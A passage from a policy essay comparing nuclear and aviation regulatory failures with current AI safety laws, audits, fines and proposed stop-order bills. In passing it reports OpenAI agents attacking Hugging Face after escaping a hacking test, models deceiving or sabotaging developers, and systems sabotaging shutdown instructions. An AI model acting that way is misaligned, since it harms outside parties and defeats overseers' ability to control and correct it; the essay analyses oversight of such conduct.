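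NRC officials have also proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40% while keeping the inspectors who work full-time at each plant, Nilsen reported in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (2026). Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the NRC's loss of independence to the situation in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when the government colluded with the plant's owner and the owner's self-inspections overlooked safety problems. This does not prove that American reactors have become less safe, but a decline in safety may take years to show, as it did at Davis-Besse.

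### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an airliner's design before airlines may carry passengers in it. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Before the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. At the start of the MAX project the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

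Delegation has advantages, since Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, and flying became extremely safe under this arrangement. But the employees who represented the FAA still worked for Boeing, and Boeing badly wanted to avoid regulators requiring 737 pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if they did.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by tilting the horizontal tail. MCAS was originally designed to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and to move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor wrongly showed the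 nose too high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers didn't, nor did the officials who set pilot training requirements. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked those officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed because they believed it operated only in rare conditions. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials.

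On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond if the aircraft wrongly pushed its nose down, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Officials judged the short-term risk acceptable, much as NRC staff had done at Davis-Besse. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing another 157 people.

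China grounded the aircraft the next day and Europe the day after. The FAA followed on 13 March, once satellite data showed similarities between the two flights. It kept the MAX on the ground until 18 November 2020, although the grounding cost Boeing about $20bn and Boeing's chief executive repeatedly predicted an earlier return. In late 2019 the FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to certify each new MAX as fit to fly, and the FAA's head told the company that its timetable was unrealistic. Before lifting the ban, the FAA required Boeing to make the software compare two sensors and to limit how often the software could act. It also required pilots to train in a simulator.

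The FAA's legal powers were essentially the same before and after the crashes, but giving way to pressure had become riskier for its officials. Before the first crash, an FAA manager who insisted on more checks faced complaints from Boeing and from Congress, which had passed a law encouraging fuller use of delegation just weeks before the crash. After the second, any official who let the MAX fly too soon risked being responsible for a third. Foreign regulators had also shown that they would decide for themselves, so FAA approval alone would no longer have returned the aircraft to service worldwide.

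Congress reformed the system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of software that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must individually approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. After two years, the law also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners that lacked a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. But a legislature can give way to the same pressure as a regulator. When the deadline arrived, Boeing had not finished certifying two MAX models that lacked the alerting system, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

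In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, but nobody died. The FAA capped production of the MAX at 38 a month and kept the cap until October 2025. Investigators concluded that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed to the accident. Once again the regulator had missed a problem in the factory and then acted firmly after the problem became public.

### What carries over to AI

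The problem most likely to recur with AI is that the regulator depends on the company for information. FirstEnergy knew more about its reactor than the NRC did, and Boeing knew more about MCAS than the FAA did, but both regulators at least worked with well-understood engineering. An AI regulator would have to rely on developers for access to models whose behaviour even the developers cannot fully predict. Developers can also change a model after it has been tested, as Boeing did with MCAS. They might train the model further or connect it to new tools. Developers should therefore have to report any significant change, and approval should lapse once such a change is made. One advantage with AI is that thousands of outsiders can test a model once it is public, whereas nobody outside Boeing could try out MCAS. This does not help with models that a developer uses only internally.

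AI oversight is also short of staff. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute advertised a budget of £66m a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress set aside up to $10m for CAISI, the American testing centre, in fiscal year 2026. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom did not work on safety. By comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had $626m in 2004 and about 28 employees for every reactor, although some of them worked on other nuclear materials. Hiring more staff would not be enough to close the gap, because regulators also need people whom developers want to hire. The British institute has offered technical staff up to about £145,000, while leading developers advertise research posts at more than twice that, excluding shares.

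A regulator with too few experts of its own may delegate its work to the industry, as the FAA did, which is one way regulatory capture happens. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because each company has a great deal at stake while the harm to any one member of the public is small. Capture can also happen without anyone seeking favours. Officials who spend years with a company's engineers, and may later work for it, can come to share the company's view of a shutdown. At Davis-Besse, one NRC manager called it "clearly punitive" to close the plant when inspection equipment would not be available for another month.

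Capture is hard to prove in a particular case, because a regulator may agree with a company simply because the company is right. Better evidence comes from cases where managers overrule their own experts, and a House committee that investigated the MAX found several in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists. An AI authority could reveal such cases by publishing its staff's recommendation alongside the final decision, with trade secrets removed. AI institutes with only voluntary access to unreleased models face a further risk, because a developer that dislikes their findings can refuse to cooperate next time. A legal right of access would remove that threat.

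Current AI bodies also have something like the Atomic Energy Commission's double mandate. Britain's institute belongs to the ministry that promotes the country's technology industry. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which in 2025 replaced "safety" in the center's name with "standards and innovation" and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act and also supports European AI development. Separating promotion from oversight would probably help, but the aviation record suggests it would not be enough. Congress took the promotion of air travel out of the FAA's main duties in 1996, more than twenty years before the MAX crashes.

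Visible accidents have done more than any change of mandate to make regulators firm. Before Fukushima, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A new, separate authority replaced it in 2012. In November 2024, more than thirteen years after the disaster, that authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because the owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it. The NRC had given way in unclear cases like this one.

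Most of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also followed accidents, but the first serious accident with a more capable model may be a catastrophe. Near misses can prompt some of the same precautions as accidents if someone outside the company learns of them. Before Davis-Besse, the NRC knew that acid had damaged the lids of two other reactors in 1987, but it had assigned nobody to keep checking whether it was happening again. An AI regulator could assign a permanent team to watch for recurring problems, with the right to see every developer's incident reports and a duty to publish its findings.

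## What current AI rules fix, and who can change them

California, New York and Illinois have all passed safety laws for frontier AI, but a developer does not need a licence to release its product there, as the owner of a nuclear reactor would. The European Union does not require a licence either, although its regulator has more power to object after release. These laws mostly attach legal duties to the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves, so how tightly the laws bind a developer depends on how easily it can rewrite its framework.

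### Setting a level or enforcing a promise

A legislature can decide for itself how much danger is acceptable, for example by banning the release of any model that creates an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The developer's own view of the right threshold then has no legal force. Alternatively, the legislature can require each company to publish a safety framework and penalise any company that departs from it. Each company then chooses its own threshold and is bound by it until it changes the framework.

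Suppose two companies finish equally dangerous models. One has promised to wait until outside testers confirm that its safeguards work, and the other has promised only to "consider further testing where appropriate". Both then release their models immediately, without outside tests. A law that set a required safety level would treat the companies alike, but a law that enforced their own frameworks would punish only the first. That company would then have a reason to promise less next time.

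There is still a reasonable case for enforcing companies' own frameworks, because legislators seldom know where to set a threshold and fixed numbers go out of date. California's legislature also acknowledged its limited aim. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that the intent is "to create more transparency" and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. Even so, a developer that ignores its own strict framework now breaks the law, whereas before 2026 it mainly risked its reputation.

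### What each law requires

The three state laws share most of their wording. Their main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500m in the previous year. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

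Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the main section of California's SB 53, such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The section does not set the thresholds. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

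New York's law is slightly more demanding. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects. A new office in the state's financial regulator has to agree to any change in the reporting schedule. No large developer may develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with that office. The statement only has to give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer with a reckless framework could still meet this licence-like requirement.

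The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning roughly those large enough to affect the whole EU market. A code of practice drafted by independent experts sets out how they should do so. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the code as voluntary and notes that following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

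That chapter is stricter than anything in the American laws. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and to add a safety margin for dangers that its tests may have missed. The signatory may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company still defines "acceptable", but it must justify the definition to the European Commission's AI Office, which can dispute it under the Act.

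| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, framework and audits in January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for older ones |
| What the developer must do | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a detailed framework and follow it | Publish a framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories proceed only if they find the risks acceptable |
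| Who writes the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, though the AI Office can object |
| How the developer may amend them | At will, publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days | As in California | As in California | Signatories send the AI Office the full text within five business days, with reasons |
| Who checks | The Attorney General | A state office and the Attorney General | A private auditor, a state agency and the Attorney General | The AI Office |

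The European rules have two enforcement dates (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Because of the gap between them, the AI Office cannot enforce the rules for two years against models that were already on sale when the duties began.

### How a developer changes its framework

SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to ask anyone's permission or wait before the change takes effect. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define a material modification, so the developer also initially decides whether a change must be published and justified.

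Suppose tests on 1 March show that a new model has crossed a threshold. The board raises the threshold on 2 March, and the company releases the model on 3 March. On a literal reading, the company has until 1 April to publish the new threshold and its reasons. The Attorney General could reply, with good reason, that a company must follow its published framework, so an unpublished change does not count. But the company could avoid this argument by posting the new text on 2 March, before the release.

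The justification does not have to be persuasive. A company can meet the requirement by writing that it raised the threshold because a competitor had released a similar model, as long as this is true. The Attorney General could sue over a false explanation, since SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company may also redact parts of the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

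Signatories to the European code have to give fuller notice when they change their frameworks. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of how and why the framework changed, and the AI Office receives the unredacted text. The framework must also remain at least "state-of-the-art". This requirement would give the AI Office grounds to challenge a company that fell well below its peers, but much weaker grounds if every company relaxed its framework together.

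New York's office has modest duties but could become more important, because it can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks. It might try to require notice before a change takes effect. A developer would probably object that the legislature had already allowed 30 days, and a court would have to decide whether a regulation could shorten that period.

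### The test case of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. California's SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks and did not stop the change.

The withdrawn promise was in a different document from the one the law enforced. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under SB 53, and announced that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Rewriting the voluntary policy did not in itself change the framework required by law. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another. This is honest if the company labels them clearly, as Anthropic did, but the law then enforces only the promises the company was willing to make enforceable.

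If the pause commitment had instead been in the statutory framework, Anthropic would have had to publish the new text and a justification by 26 March. It did publish both on the day the new policy took effect, and Holden Karnofsky's long essay gave more explanation than the law would have required.

SB 53 might even have encouraged the withdrawal. Its ban on misleading statements covers any public statement a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy. A company that no longer intends to pause takes a legal risk if it keeps advertising a promise to pause, and it can remove that risk by deleting the promise. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so Anthropic was probably in little danger, but a company still has more legal reason to drop a promise it might not keep than to leave it in place.

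The RAISE Act would have produced the same result because its rule on amendments is almost identical. Under Illinois's law, an auditor would have checked afterwards whether Anthropic had followed its framework and published the change on time. But abandoning a promise through the permitted procedure would not have counted as a violation.

The EU would not have prevented the change either, but under the EU code that Anthropic has signed, the company could still proceed only if it found a model's risks acceptable. The code makes no exception to that requirement for a developer whose rivals are less careful. (It does make one on security, where a developer need not protect a model that is less capable than one already free to download.) If Anthropic justified a release mainly on the grounds that competitors were just as dangerous, the AI Office could ask how that made the risk acceptable. Anthropic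 would still answer with criteria it had written itself, and nobody yet knows how hard the AI Office would challenge them.

None of the four laws would have kept the promise in place. To do that, a law would have had to restrict how the company could change it. If SB 53 had covered the pause commitment and required 90 days' notice before a company loosened its framework, the old promise would have stayed in force until 25 May. Legislators and customers would have had time to respond, and any model finished in the meantime would have had to meet the old terms. A stricter rule would require an outside body to approve any loosening. Both rules would also delay good revisions and make companies more reluctant to make promises. A minimum standard set by law would reduce the last problem, because companies would have to meet it even if they promised less.

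### Auditors chosen by the company

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires frontier developers to undergo independent audits, so that outsiders don't have to trust a company's account of its own compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state law to require such audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a wider shift from companies reporting on themselves to outsiders verifying those reports.

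From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, describe any material deviations, and assess whether the people responsible for safety have enough authority inside the company. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted report within 30 days. In that version, state officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy.

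The audit would catch a company that skipped a test it had promised, but not one whose framework was too weak, because the auditor compares the company's conduct with the framework and has no duty to judge its thresholds. The company also chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, so the auditor has an interest in being rehired even when payment by results is banned.

An experiment in India suggests how much auditors' independence matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors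 reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Smoke is easier to measure than a model's abilities, so the same reforms might achieve less in AI. But Illinois could choose the auditors itself and pay them from fees collected from developers without solving any technical problem.

There would also need to be enough auditors to choose from. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence. A specialist firm would have only a handful of frontier developers as possible clients, so losing one would seriously harm its business.

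Embedded evaluators, such as the outside experts Dario Amodei has promised to admit to Anthropic, could see much more than auditors do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has pledged to match that promise. Evaluators who work beside the engineers can notice an abandoned test or a nervous safety team that may not appear in the documents an auditor reads once a year. They may also be able to ask about almost anything, but the companies invited them and could withdraw the invitation. Illinois auditors have a legal right of access, though only to answer a narrow question. A law that gave embedded evaluators a right to stay and to report to a regulator would combine secure access with broad scope.

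The European code already gives outside testers some protection. After releasing a model, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. However, these evaluators get access only once the model is on the market, and the company sets the criteria for selecting them.

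### The first compliance disputes

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it launched with a "High" rating for cyber risk, which it applied as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it did not believe this one could. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law.

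The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53, so no court will settle the argument unless that office sues. The case shows a practical weakness in enforcing a company's own text. OpenAI wrote the unclear sentence, benefited from its ambiguity, and could rewrite it for its next model. Contract law partly remedies this problem, because courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it. A legislature could apply the same principle to safety frameworks, which would give developers a reason to write them clearly.

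Incident reporting also depends heavily on definitions. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may not count as one. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only on a catastrophic scale. A model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls counts if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it happens during a test designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the incident might qualify, but a lawyer could argue either side.

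If OpenAI did file a report, the public has no right to see it, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state will publish anonymised totals each year, starting in January 2027. The European code is better suited to near misses. A signatory must reassess its whole framework if an incident or near miss involving its own model, or a similar one, suggests the risks are no longer acceptable. Under that wording, the Hugging Face attack should have prompted a review at OpenAI and possibly at its competitors.

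The EU has had little time to build an enforcement record, since the AI Office could not use its powers over new models until 2 August 2026. The obvious first step is a request for information. This is weaker than an order to change a model, but the Act lets the Commission fine a developer that withholds information or gives a misleading answer. The answers could also show whether signatories apply the tiers in their frameworks or only publish them. A request does not establish that anyone has broken the law, and a developer can answer it fully without changing its practices.

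### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would appoint someone above these three layers to oversee the accord. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

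The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, views the accord favourably, and there are good arguments for that view. Companies can adapt a voluntary arrangement faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and a bad arrangement does less damage because any company can leave it. The accord also includes several close competitors, which reduces each company's fear that its caution will only help the others. Board committees and auditors have some effect even without legal force, because a director who has received a written warning can less easily claim ignorance later.

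Critics object that the companies are policing themselves, and the Associated Press used the word "self-police" in its headline about the signing. The accord still leaves the final decisions with the companies. This is its weakest point, and it was already a weakness of the company frameworks. An external auditor may advise against a release, but the company can release the model anyway, and a signatory that finds the accord too burdensome can leave. The presidential overseer comes from outside the companies but has no legal power over them.

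Some supporters answer that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company for breaking a public promise, which is partly right. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long pursued companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, then rewrote its policy and applied the new terms to information it already held. A developer might face a similar case if it won customers with a safety promise and then quietly abandoned it.

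But the analogy is strained, because Gateway's customers had given the company personal information that it then misused, whereas the people most at risk from a dangerous model may never have dealt with its developer or read its promises. The FTC would usually have to show that a promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It would be hard to accuse a company of deception if it openly left the accord before releasing a model. The FTC's commissioners would also have to decide to sue, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss them at will. He may not want his own accord tested in court.

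California may be a more likely enforcer. The state's SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and a signatory's false claim to be following the accord could count as one. If it did, the accord would have some legal effect, but only against companies that misrepresent what they do.

### How firm the laws have been

New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban set a loose safety level that would have applied regardless of what a company's framework promised. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment replaced the original article with text close to California's and dropped the ban.

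New York's amendments to the RAISE Act also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The start date moved from 90 days after the bill became law to 1 January 2027.

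Some of these changes had advantages. Similar duties in two large states save companies from writing two frameworks, and the new state office may prove more useful than a high penalty that nobody imposes. The changes also applied to every developer and came before anyone had a particular model to protect. But they removed the ban on unreasonable risk, the provision that a company could not have escaped by amending its own documents. California had lost a similar ban in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have prohibited releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Both states ended up with laws that hold companies to the frameworks they write themselves.

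The EU postponed part of the AI Act six days before it was due to apply. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That was true, and enforcing rules that companies had no agreed way to meet would have been unfair. But it also means that a regulator can loosen a law by failing to finish the preparations. The duties of frontier developers kept their original dates.

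Those duties may still need changing for better reasons. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter said they wanted a way to keep it current, including emergency updates that could take effect immediately in "very rare and exceptional cases". They had assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. If many more cross the Act's computing threshold, there will be pressure to relax the chapter for everyone. It would be better to exempt the companies that pose little risk.

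The state laws face a greater danger from the federal government, because Congress can override them. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges, but the threat of a lawsuit may make states more cautious about enforcing their laws.

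The states also allow federal standards to replace some of their own requirements. California may let developers satisfy its incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its whole act, if the federal standard includes equivalent audits. This spares companies duplicate work, but federal officials can usually withdraw a guidance document more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. Illinois officials would then have to notice the withdrawal and update the state's own guidance.

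SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. All three state laws also exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. If the Defense Department wanted a model sooner than the developer's framework allowed, a contract requiring early delivery might override the state's requirement that the developer follow its framework. A court might interpret the contract exception narrowly, since a developer can often satisfy both its contract and its framework by delivering a safer model. But if the developer could not satisfy both, it and the federal agency could set that requirement aside without California's approval.

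## Whether penalties and stop orders are strong enough

California, New York and Illinois can fine a developer that ignores its own safety framework, but a fine will deter the developer only if it exceeds what the breach is worth. Legislators who rely on fines therefore have to guess how much the company stands to gain. A stop order forbids the release, so nobody has to make that estimate. Stop orders still depend on penalties, because a company may consider defying one, but defiance of an order that names a particular model is much easier to prove than a departure from a vaguely worded framework.

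### What a breach costs

In the invented pledge example, a company gained $7bn by releasing a model it had promised to hold back. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1m per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows $1m for the first violation and $3m for each later one. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15m if that is more. For a hypothetical developer with $65bn in revenue, 3% is $1.95bn.

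The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), both introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would add daily fines.

| Rule | Maximum fine | What it would take to reach $7bn |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1m per violation | 7,000 violations |
| New York RAISE Act | $1m, then $3m per violation | 2,334 violations |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | Turnover of $233bn |
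| FRONTIER Act, ordinary breach | $1m per violation per day | 7,000 days |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10m per violation per day | 700 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary breach | $2m per day | 3,500 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $20m per day | 350 days |

Illinois's SB 315 also relies on civil penalties. If all three states imposed New York's higher maximum for the same release, the developer would pay $9m, about 0.1% of what it gained. Fines of that size can enforce small duties, such as filing a report on time, because a company saves little by neglecting them, but they won't deter a company from releasing its most valuable product.

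The EU's fine is large enough for a board to discuss, but it covers only 28% of the gap. Because the fine is capped at a share of the previous financial year's turnover, a developer whose revenue had since tripled would pay at most 1% of its current revenue. If a breach had a one-in-two chance of being detected, deterring it would take a $14bn fine, about 22% of the hypothetical developer's turnover.

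Daily fines have to be compared with the daily gain from a breach, because both build up over time. If the $7bn arrives evenly over a year, the company gains about $19m a day. A fine of $20m a day just exceeds that, while $10m a day takes away about half. If the same sum arrives evenly over two years, either fine exceeds the daily gain. Neither fine is large enough if most of the gain comes early. If releasing a model three weeks before a rival is worth the whole $7bn, three weeks of fines at $20m a day would cost the company only $420m.

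If a company secretly defied an order to stop training, an employee would be the most likely person to report it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a separate bill to protect AI whistleblowers went to a House committee in May 2025, but the committee had not taken it up for amendment by late November 2026.

### Losses larger than the fine

Private lawsuits can already cost a developer more than American safety laws can. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle claims by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for one safety violation. But copyright law sets damages for each work, so the authors did not have to prove their individual losses. Victims of a cyberattack would have to show that the developer's carelessness had caused their injuries. They could also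 collect no more than the company owned, and its value would probably collapse after a catastrophe. Liability therefore deters moderate harms better than the extreme ones that stop orders are meant for.

Investors could impose a bigger loss than a court. Fortune (2026) reported that when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had recently filed for a stock market flotation and its latest valuation was above $900bn. A 1% fall would be about $9bn, more than the whole gain in the pledge example. However, investors might welcome a profitable release that broke a safety rule. They would be more likely to lower the company's valuation if an order took the product off the market. Boeing's experience suggests this, since the 737 MAX grounding cost it about 80 times its criminal fine of $244m.

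Losing government contracts can also hurt a developer, but officials can impose that penalty for reasons unrelated to safety. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", which Rozenshtein (2026) calls legally dubious in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. If a developer can be penalized this way for displeasing an official, it has less reason to believe that obeying the safety rules will protect its contracts.

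Personal penalties may be the strongest deterrent. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. Existing export law allows up to twenty. A company can pay a fine out of the revenue from the release, but its chief executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally. The engineers whose help the executive would need could also go to prison. But prosecutors have to prove that the violation was wilful. They could plausibly do this if an order had named the model, though it would be very difficult if the company had only departed from an ambiguous sentence in its own framework.

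### Who could order a halt

The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks the 3% fine. The Commission may first negotiate with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. The Act does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission cannot halt a training run.

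The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use inside the company, as well as its release. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too imminent. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis. Both kinds of order would also cover altered copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not evade the order by renaming the model.

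The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This is a considerable improvement on having an auditor only compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework.

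The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response after certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, or unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or did $100m of damage.

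| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a halt | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director |
| On what finding | That it is necessary and appropriate | An imminent catastrophic risk | A listed incident has occurred outside structured testing |
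| For how long | No fixed limit | Up to 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days at a time | No fixed limit |
| What review | EU courts | A hearing within the department, then a federal court for final orders | A petition to the same Secretary within 48 hours, and a federal appeals court |
| Internal training | Not covered | Covered | Not expressly covered |

The two American bills have different weaknesses. A halt under the FRONTIER Act ends unless the Secretary renews it based on new findings, so the model can return if the government does nothing. A halt under the AI Kill Switch Act continues until somebody lifts it, but it can begin only after an incident.

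That incident may also have to happen outside a test. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents began their attack inside a test. The government could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and OpenAI had lost control of this test. Removing the exclusion for any test that harms an outsider would be simpler.

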